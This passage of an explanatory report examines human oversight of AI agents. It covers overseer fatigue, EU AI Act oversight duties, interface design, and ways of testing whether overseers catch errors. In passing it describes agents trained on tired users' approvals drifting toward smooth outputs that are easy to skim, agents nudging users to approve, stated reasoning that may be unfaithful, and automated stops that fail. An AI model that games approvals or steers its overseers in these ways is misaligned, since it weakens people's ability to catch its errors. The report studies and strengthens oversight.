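The operators discussed so far were short of time, information or practice. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using AI agents also erodes the abilities that supervision requires, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". This is a position paper that reviews other people's research and reports no experiment of its own.

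Some of that research directly examines people who use automation and links prolonged use to lost skills, weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and overreliance. An early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Developers who supervise coding agents report that the work is dull and that they feel distant from the code they have to review.

Most of this evidence concerns automation or AI assistance in general. Lower brain activity in people who write essays with a chatbot, for example, doesn't necessarily mean they have become worse at supervising an agent. To show that supervising agents erodes skill, researchers would have to test the same supervisors repeatedly over months and compare them with people doing similar work without agents. They would also have to distinguish lasting loss of skill from approval fatigue, which might go away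 after a night's sleep. Mitchell and colleagues call for more empirical research on such skill decline.

The rest is argument, and its most original part concerns training. Companies often treat users' approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later users then check less carefully, so their approvals are even less informative. This loop could arise without anyone intending it. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop only as a potential one. A company could check for it by comparing approvals with an independent assessment of whether the approved actions were right.

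They also answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as people adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too quickly for habits to keep up. This is a good reason to expect people to adapt slowly, but it doesn't show that they won't adapt. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do, which suggests that people do change how they supervise, whether or not they get better at it.

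They argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem on their own, because a worn-out supervisor won't read them closely either. They accept that better tools are necessary, but want employers to act as well. Employers could schedule breaks, move people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for how much they approve. Bainbridge similarly suggested in 1983 that operators should run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift.

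Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether supervisors are still paying attention, and giving them a break or retraining if they miss the errors. But Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling supervisors about the tests in advance and revealing each planted error afterwards might avoid this loss of trust. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that employers could use the results to monitor and rank their staff.

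### Which supervision should machines do?

If people are bad at watching for rare failures and get worse with practice, it seems reasonable to give this task to machines. Bainbridge reached the same conclusion about unlikely faults and very fast ones. Mitchell and colleagues also want automated checks on matters that need no judgement, and mention "guardian agents" that would watch for signs of a supervisor losing focus. So the disagreement is mostly about how much to automate. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, which supports automating a good deal.

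Automated supervision brings back Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm isn't working. In OpenAI's September incident, the alert worked but the automatic stop did not, so a person had to end the run. A system that fails closed stops when a check breaks down completely, and somebody will then come to look. But the system keeps running if the check still works in part and misses dangers. Finding those failures takes regular tests with known dangers, and someone with enough time to study what got through.

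People are better suited to that kind of work. Bainbridge observed that they can be impressive problem solvers, but are much less effective under time pressure. A machine can make the urgent decision as long as it errs towards a state in which waiting does no harm. If an automated check found two wedding dates in Ana's mailbox, it could hold the payment without knowing which was right, and Ana could confirm the date later.

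## What do laws require of these interfaces, and can compliance be tested?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reports that several countries, including Argentina, Uganda and South Africa, already require some human involvement in decisions made with AI. The European Union's AI Act is more specific and lists what the person overseeing a system must be able to do. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, or as a safety component in products such as medical devices. An agent that books a holiday is not high-risk, so these rules wouldn't help Ana. Driverless cars mostly come under separate vehicle-approval law, and a 2026 amendment moved AI in machinery to the machinery rules.

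The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it in its work.

| Article | Duty | Who must fulfil it | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | Supply instructions that state the system's capabilities, limits and accuracy, and help people interpret its output | Provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, override it and stop it | Provider, partly through measures that the deployer carries out | December 2027 or August 2028 |
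| 26 | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system and suspend its use if it poses a risk | Deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 86 | Explain the system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, to a person it seriously affects | Deployer | August 2026 |

Articles 13, 14 and 26 were due to apply in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers new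 units of an existing model, which gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterward.

The postponement does not cover Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. A deployer may therefore owe someone an explanation more than a year before the provider has to supply the instructions the deployer would use to write it. But the exemption for older systems applies to the whole Act, so a company could argue that it owes no explanations for a system it already uses, and courts may have to decide whether that is correct.

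*EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, contrasts this right with the EU's data protection law, whose article on automated decisions covers only decisions made without human involvement. Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI's output, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee click "confirm". The bank doesn't have to describe how the model works internally. A letter that explains how the bank used the system and names the missed payment in March would probably meet most of the requirement.

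### Features and states of mind

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". An inspector can check whether a product has these functions. But the overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. No provider can guarantee these states of mind, and the Act requires only that providers make them possible.

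Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility for automation bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. The provider has to enable awareness of the bias, while the deployer chooses the overseers and sets their workload. The 2026 amendment also weakened a duty that applies to all AI systems. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to "support the development" of that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. None of these articles states what share of a system's errors the overseers should catch.

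Suppose a university buys a program that marks exams. The manual reports how often the program agrees with human examiners, and a note on the screen warns that people tend to trust AI too much. Each answer has a button for changing the mark, and another button halts the program and saves the marks so far. The lecturer who oversees the program has taken a course and has the authority to overrule it. An auditor could check off each of these measures as present.

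The lecturer has 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. The program tends to give full marks to answers that use the right terms in a muddled argument, and these look fine at a glance. She corrects three of the eight wrong marks. She knows about automation bias and all the buttons work, but she doesn't have time to read the answers. Article 26 entitles her to "necessary support", which could include enough time, although time is not explicitly mentioned.

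### What overseers want from an interface

Her workload comes from four design workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). The 12 participants were students and researchers in computer science or psychology, and all had marking experience. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for two exercises with 41 answers each.

Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, because they were doing the AI's job as well as their own. One said the answers were laid out like an ordinary exam, so she had "reverted to old habits". On reflection, participants thought it better to check only some answers, such as those with full marks or none, unusual ones, or those where a few points decided whether a student failed.

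The groups then designed their own interfaces on paper. They wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI marks, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with other people. Two groups left out the button for accepting each mark, so that users would not feel they had to re-mark everything. One participant wanted to begin with the marks the AI was least sure of, "where they need me most". Another group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other markers. Faas and colleagues used these ideas and research on job design to develop twelve considerations, such as giving overseers varied work and showing them the effect of their corrections.

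The workshops are better evidence of what makes oversight tedious than of what makes it effective. The results don't include how many wrong marks people caught, and nobody tested the paper designs. Some of the features participants wanted could make oversight worse. Sorting by the AI's confidence puts its most confident errors last, and one group's dancing penguin might make people trust the marks more than they should.

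Participants' feelings may also affect which errors they look for. One who searched for undeserved full marks felt bad about taking points from students. Another, who wanted to keep students from failing because of an AI error, had a better experience. If most overseers react this way, an interface that lets them choose what to check will probably leave more grades too high than too low.

### Who gets the blame?

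One workshop participant insisted that somebody has to be responsible for a grade, and "we can't say it is the AI". The lecturer who signed off the marks is the obvious candidate, although she couldn't have checked them properly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The overseer takes the blame, which protects the organisations that built the system or set the workload.

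Lawmakers can make this worse by assuming that a person in the process can act. EDPS (2025), a report from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists several wrong assumptions about human oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide and suitable ways to override the system. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve predetermined decisions gives an automated process only a "veneer" of oversight. They think an organisation that relies on such a person should have to argue in detail that the arrangement works.

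Faas and colleagues use four conditions for effective oversight that also help in judging whether blame is fair. The overseer must have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see when she should, control over her own behaviour (she isn't exhausted, for example), and the intention to do the job properly. The lecturer had the power and presumably the intention, but she could not get the knowledge in 15 seconds. Whoever gave her 20 minutes is therefore mainly responsible for the five wrong marks she missed, and a provider that knew about the weakness and didn't mention it may share the responsibility.

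The idea of meaningful human control is an attempt to state this more generally. Liu and Xu trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later based the idea on a theory of moral responsibility and set two conditions for it. The mechanism that produces an action must respond to reasons for and against the action, and somebody must own that mechanism.

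The marking program's marks should change when an argument gets better or worse, but not when only the vocabulary does. An identifiable person at the university must also have understood the program and accepted responsibility for using it. On this account, having someone click to approve each mark is neither necessary nor sufficient for the university to have meaningful control over the system.

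Critics find the concept of meaningful human control too vague to put into law. The United States has objected that it is subjective and ambiguous, and Liu and Xu acknowledge that it has no agreed definition and no place yet in international humanitarian law. Governments can all support the phrase while meaning different things by it. The word "effective" in Article 14 is similarly vague. Liu and Xu quote a more practical definition, under which people have meaningful control if they can make informed choices in time to influence the system. An investigator could check each part of that definition by finding out what the lecturer knew, how long she had, and whether her corrections took effect.

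### Should the law prescribe the design?

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, suggest regulating the features of an agent's interface directly. They examined 22 agent systems, including commercial products and research prototypes, and found six patterns that a law could require.

| Pattern | What the user gets | Main difficulty |
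| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A step-by-step record | The stated reasoning may be unfaithful, or too long to read |
| Transfer of control | Ways to interrupt the agent or take over | Some actions may be half finished |
| Watch mode | The agent works on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, only while the user watches, and collects less information there | Watching does not guarantee attention |
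| User rules | Conditions under which the agent must ask, which override its power to approve its own actions | Rules can be ambiguous, and the agent may nudge people to approve |
| Editable memory | A list of what the agent has stored about the user, which she can correct or delete | A company can bury it in a settings menu |
| Visible sandbox | A display of the closed environment the agent works in, and of whether anything has leaked out | A poor measure may give false reassurance |

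Laws already set requirements for other interfaces. Several countries require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails, and accessibility laws require screens that people with disabilities can use. Feng and colleagues argue that requiring a button also forces a company to change the underlying software, since a "take over" control won't work without software to support it.

Feng and colleagues would have regulators start with the patterns that the market rewards least. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning because customers like it, but few show the state of the sandbox. This is a sensible way to use a regulator's limited time, but market incentives can change. Codex users have complained about losing reasoning summaries, and Feng and colleagues want to regulate the popular patterns too, in case developers drop them. The sandbox's state is also an odd thing to show ordinary users.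 Ana wouldn't know what to do if a panel showed that her agent's sandbox was 14 days old, though an outside auditor might.

Designs written into law can also become outdated. In 2026, Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, so a 2024 law requiring a person to approve every action might have entrenched the weaker safeguard, even if it seemed prudent at the time. Feng and colleagues call their six patterns a starting point because they expect new ones to appear as interfaces change.

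Users may also ignore what the law makes companies show them. EU privacy law led to cookie banners, which many people click away unread, and some companies designed the banners to steer visitors towards consent. Users could easily click past a notice about automation bias too. Feng and colleagues want designers to help write the rules, and they want tests with users to catch such effects. They ran no such tests themselves, so their study shows which features are common or possible, but not which ones help people supervise an agent.

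The unsubscribe button has worked better than the cookie banner, probably because people use it only when they want to stop receiving emails. If so, a law should favour controls that users can operate when they choose, such as a stop button or an editable memory, over notices that require their attention every time.

### Testing whether oversight works

A regulator could instead leave the design open and require evidence that users catch errors. Langer and colleagues contrast two ways of checking compliance. An auditor with a checklist confirms that a stop button exists and that overseers have been trained and told about automation bias. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period, and testers measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correctly override those outputs.

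To test the marking program, researchers would recruit lecturers who normally mark such exams and give them their usual workload and the standard interface. The researchers would plant errors among the program's real marks without revealing where. They would mainly measure what share of the planted errors the lecturers caught, what share of correct marks the lecturers wrongly changed, whether their corrections were right, and how long they took. A comparison group could work without the program or with a different interface.

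Such a test needs many errors. If lecturers caught 45 out of 50, their catch rate would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 79% to 96%. The interval would be wider still if a few people had checked most of the answers, because one careless person could then change the result considerably.

Realistic tests also take a long time when errors are rare. If a system goes wrong once in 1,000 outputs and each takes 15 seconds to check, reviewers need about 208 hours to come across 50 errors. Planting an error in every 50th output reduces this to about ten hours, but people who keep finding errors stay alert, so the result would make the product look better than it is. Testers could instead plant errors in people's ordinary work, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, but only a few over several months.

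Testing with planted errors also requires a known right answer. A miscounted total has one, but an unfair shortlist of job applicants may not, because a system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Langer and colleagues add that a result from one workplace may not hold in another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after the software or the staff change. The cost of testing would burden small companies most.

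They suggest combining the methods, for instance by testing with users when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would not have helped the university, whose checklist gave a clear result that was wrong about what mattered. It would be better to decide based on how much harm a missed error could do, and to require user tests for the most dangerous systems even when they score well on the checklist.

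For now, the Act requires oversight to be effective but sets no test for it. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had since published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

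The standard on human oversight is a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists its contents, which include clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overload, and on "Testing for automation bias". According to DIN, public comment on the draft closed on 7 October 2026. Other documents offer advice. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is a draft international standard, and AESIA (2025), from Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives practical recommendations until the European standards are ready.

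No published harmonised standard therefore requires a provider to show that typical users catch errors under a normal workload. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one available. The clause on automation bias could change this if the final version requires measured results from real overseers, but if a documented warning is enough, the marking program will pass.
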